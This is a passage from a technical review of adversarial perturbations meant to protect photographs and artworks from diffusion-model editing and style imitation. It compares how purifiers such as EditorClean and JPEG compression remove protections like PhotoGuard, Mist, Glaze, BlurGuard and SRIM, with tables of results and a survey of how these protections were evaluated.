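The first row is the baseline for the others, showing how much each purifier changes the edit when there is no perturbation to remove. EditorClean brings AdvPaint, DiffusionGuard and SDS to within 0.02 of its baseline, so very little of their effect remains. GridPure changes edits much more in general, but compared with its own baseline, it removes nearly all of every protection's effect.

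PhotoGuard and Mist resist EditorClean best, though this seems to depend partly on the purifier's settings. When Zhao and colleagues had it add more noise first, PhotoGuard's score fell from 0.365 to 0.322 and Mist's from 0.343 to 0.320. The perturbation budget matters even more. At 8/255, the six protections scored between 0.38 and 0.45 before purification and between 0.255 and 0.267 after EditorClean, about the same as unprotected pictures.

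At 16/255, purification mostly improves the protected photograph, because the perturbation was so visible. EditorClean lowered the LPIPS between the original photograph and the protected version from 0.462 to 0.297 for PhotoGuard, and from 0.258 to 0.106 for DiffusionGuard. But IMPRESS, the purifier that Xu and colleagues used against HAAD, made the pictures worse in every case.

The edits also look better after purification. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, gave edits of PhotoGuard-protected pictures an average score of −0.248 without EditorClean and 0.015 with it. Unprotected pictures that were also cleaned scored 0.063.

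### Switching to another editor

Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the failure to poor transfer between models, which they call model mismatch. Their measurements on Stable Diffusion 2.0 offer little support for this explanation. Without purification, the six protections scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on that model, nearly the same as on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two models have essentially the same image encoder, so the mismatch was small.

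More distant editors seem to make a bigger difference. Zhao and colleagues gave the same protected pictures to Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, Seedream, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini, and report that all five edited them successfully. The evidence is a few example pictures without scores, but it agrees with Nasery and colleagues' measurements on commercial services.

They then recomputed three of the protections on Step1X-Edit itself, a diffusion transformer. EditorClean lowered the LPIPS from 0.336 to 0.199 for PhotoGuard, from 0.422 to 0.188 for AdvDM and from 0.419 to 0.175 for Mist. Computing the perturbation on the editor therefore doesn't protect it from a purifier built on a different transformer. The test has no figures for purified but unprotected pictures, so it's unclear how much protection remains.

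It is also unclear whether these three protections stopped the edits even without purification. The CLIP score, which measures how well an edit matches its instruction, was between 20.6 and 21.3 for the protected pictures and 20.35 for the clean ones, so the editor appears to have followed the instruction. However, Zhao and colleagues describe the unpurified edits as severely distorted, which the CLIP score could miss.

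### Glaze and the imitation of artists

Artists need a perturbation to survive for longer, because an imitator may collect their pictures and train a model on them months later. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), which was made to protect artists, first uses style transfer to make a copy of the artwork in a different style. It then perturbs the original so that an image encoder gives it features close to the copy's. An imitator's model should then learn the wrong style. The restyled copy is the target, in the terms used for PhotoGuard, and each artwork gets its own.

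Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They processed protected artworks with low-effort methods, such as adding noise and then upscaling the picture, and trained generators on the results. In a user study, people compared the generators' imitations with ones made from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues concluded that imitators can easily get around all three protections and that the tools give artists a false sense of security.

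The user study is important because most research on purification relies on automatic scores such as LPIPS, which can't distinguish an imitation that is merely different from one that is bad. Since the processing methods were off-the-shelf tools, an imitator doesn't need to know how Glaze works to defeat it.

Zhao and colleagues found much the same with automatic scores. They trained textual inversion, which learns a new word for a style, on works by three artists protected at 8/255, then used a classifier to check whether the generated pictures showed the right style. The table gives the percentage that did, which was 99.7% without protection.

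| Protection | Not purified | JPEG | EditorClean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvDM | 9.0 | 66.0 | 99.7 |
| Mist | 0.7 | 90.3 | 99.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 12.3 | 92.3 | 97.7 |
| SDS | 16.7 | 64.7 | 99.7 |

JPEG compression alone, which many pictures go through anyway, restored most of the imitation. The results for DreamBooth, which retrains the generator, were similar after EditorClean. With PhotoGuard, 24% of the generated pictures showed the right kind of subject before purification and 61% after, compared with 59% for unprotected pictures. The protection remained more effective in HAAD's own purification tests, but they didn't include a purifier like EditorClean.

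### BlurGuard: noise with a more natural spectrum

If purifiers mainly remove noise that looks unnatural, the owner can try to make the noise look natural. BlurGuard does this by blurring the perturbation, which takes away its finest detail. The right amount of blur depends on the content, since noise that would stand out in a clear sky may pass unnoticed in grass. BlurGuard therefore proceeds as follows:

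1. Divide the photograph into regions with an image-segmentation model.
2. Add random noise and adjust the blur in each region until the power at each frequency is close to that of the original photograph.
3. Fix the blur and optimise the perturbation with PhotoGuard's encoder objective, plus a penalty for deviating from the original spectrum.

With $P_b$ for the average power of a picture in frequency band $b$, the penalty is

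$$L_{\text{freq}} = \max_b \left| \log \frac{P_b(\hat x)}{P_b(x)} \right|$$

Taking the maximum means that a large excess in a single band counts in full, even if all the others match.

Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard on 80 photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 16/255. They applied seven purifiers to each protected photograph and counted only the result that was worst for the protection. The table gives the FID between edits of protected and unprotected photographs, and a higher FID means more protection. The last column gives the LPIPS between the original and the protected photograph.

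| Protection | FID before | FID after | Share kept | Visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% | 0.34 |
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% | 0.36 |
| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% | 0.35 |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% | 0.30 |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% | 0.21 |

The 92.9% overstates BlurGuard's advantage, because its effect was by far the weakest before purification. After purification, it leads AdvDM by about 10 points, and its perturbation is also less visible. The table has no row for unprotected pictures put through the same purifiers, so part of every figure in the "after" column may come from the purifiers themselves.

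BlurGuard's lead varies a lot between tests. On inpainting, its FID after purification was 162.9, compared with 133.8 for the next best method. The lead was only 1.1 points when Kim and colleagues recomputed the perturbations for FLUX.1-dev (85.2 against 84.1), and also at a budget of 8/255 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (84.4 against 83.3). The largest gain on the original 80 photographs came from combining the blur with Mist's objective, which raised Mist's score from 91.0 to 137.9. The blur may be more useful as an addition to other attacks than in its standard form. For imitation of artists by textual inversion, BlurGuard scored 181.9 after purification, above Glaze (169.8) but below unblurred Mist (194.0).

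Scoring each picture by its worst result across seven purifiers is a demanding test against existing tools. However, all seven predate BlurGuard, and none was built to remove smooth noise that follows the photograph's content. Someone who knew the method could train a purifier on such noise, and these scores don't measure how BlurGuard would do against it. Surviving purification also doesn't solve the problem of transfer, as BlurGuard's failure in Nasery and colleagues' tests showed.

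### Protecting a photograph at every size

Researchers usually compute a perturbation at the size the editor works with. People share much larger photographs, often of 10 megapixels or more, and the editor shrinks them to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. The owner of a 12-megapixel photograph can't know where between 1.7 and 7.1 the factor that divides its width will fall.

Guo and colleagues propose SRIM, short for scale-robust immunisation. It moves the photograph's latent away from its clean value, as EditShield does, but measures the distance after shrinking the picture:

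$$D_s(\delta) = \frac{\| E(R_s(x+\delta)) - E(R_s(x)) \|_2}{\| E(R_s(x)) \|_2}$$

Here $R_s$ shrinks the picture by a factor $s$ and $E$ is the image encoder. SRIM picks sizes that cover the whole likely range, six for a 12-megapixel photograph. Each update uses one size, and SRIM favours the sizes at which the latent has moved least so far. The usual alternative draws sizes at random and maximises the average effect, which can leave the largest and smallest sizes poorly protected.

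The table shows the LPIPS between FLUX.2-klein 4B's edits of protected and clean photographs, for 160 photographs and two instructions at a budget of 4/255. "Averaged" means the method was optimised over random sizes.

| Method | Width ÷ 2 | Width ÷ 4 | Width ÷ 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoGuard, computed at 1 megapixel | 0.186 | 0.131 | 0.077 |
| Mist, averaged | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.192 |
| SRIM's objective, averaged | 0.473 | 0.518 | 0.382 |
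| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.514 | 0.466 |

Most of SRIM's advantage over Mist comes from its objective, since the averaged version does far better than Mist. Choosing sizes from a fixed series adds protection at the smallest size, but favouring the weakest size adds no measurable protection. In a smaller test on 40 photographs, choosing sizes almost evenly from the series gave a worst score of 0.406, compared with 0.398 for the standard version.

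Guo and colleagues also estimate how well any single perturbation could work over a range of sizes. They compare its squared effect at each size with that of the best perturbation made for that size alone. In their simplified model, the lowest of these ratios is at most $C/\ln S$, where $S$ is the largest shrinking factor divided by the smallest and $C$ depends on which frequencies the editor responds to. Widening the range from fourfold to sixteenfold doubles $\ln S$, which halves this limit. For evenly spread noise, a fourfold increase in the shrinking factor alone cuts the same ratio by a factor of sixteen. Protecting many sizes at once therefore weakens the protection, but fairly mildly.

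Compression is a bigger problem. On the 40 photographs, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered SRIM's worst score from 0.398 to 0.150, and adding random noise before compression lowered it to as low as 0.077. The averaged version of Mist fell from 0.166 to 0.101 with compression alone and 0.070 with noise added first, so the large difference between the two methods almost disappeared. Slight blurring lowered SRIM's score only to 0.284. Passing the picture through FLUX.2's autoencoder left the score almost unchanged at 0.400, although SRIM used the same autoencoder to compute the perturbation.

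Guo and colleagues call these operations purification, but none of them targets SRIM. The researchers did not test a diffusion-based purifier or an opponent who knew the method. The three FLUX.2 editors in the study share an image encoder, so the results provide little evidence about editors with a different encoder.

### The state of the evidence

In their August 2026 survey of owner-side protection, Zhang and colleagues grade 34 protections against image, face and video generators by how their developers tested them. Of these, 7 were not tested against any processing after release, 9 were tested against routine processing such as compression or resizing, and 18 were tested against deliberate ("adaptive") attempts to remove or bypass them. PhotoGuard and DeContext are in the first group, EditShield is in the second, and BlurGuard is in the third. CaD is newer than the survey, and its robustness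 is still untested.

An adaptive grade means only that someone ran such a test, and the survey warns against reading it as proof of resistance. One protection with this grade weakened under purification. The grade also covers tests against quite different opponents. BlurGuard was tested against general purifiers, while DORMANT, which protects photographs from being turned into videos, was also tested against someone who fine-tuned the generator on protected pictures.

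The survey separately grades whether a protection has worked outside its developers' laboratory. Thirteen of the 34 protections have some external evidence, but for ten of them it consists only of studies with human participants, for example on how visible the perturbation is. The other three are DORMANT, IDProtector and AIR. DORMANT's developers tried it on six commercial animation services, and IDProtector was tested on commercial services that generate pictures of a given person. AIR protects against face swapping, but the outside system in its test was a face-recognition service that scored the results, not a face swapper. MIRAGE isn't in the survey's table.

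None of the 34 has evidence from sustained use. Zhang and colleagues want future evaluations to cover service updates, long-term availability and the processing that platforms apply to uploads, because a perturbation that works on the day of release has to keep working as these change.
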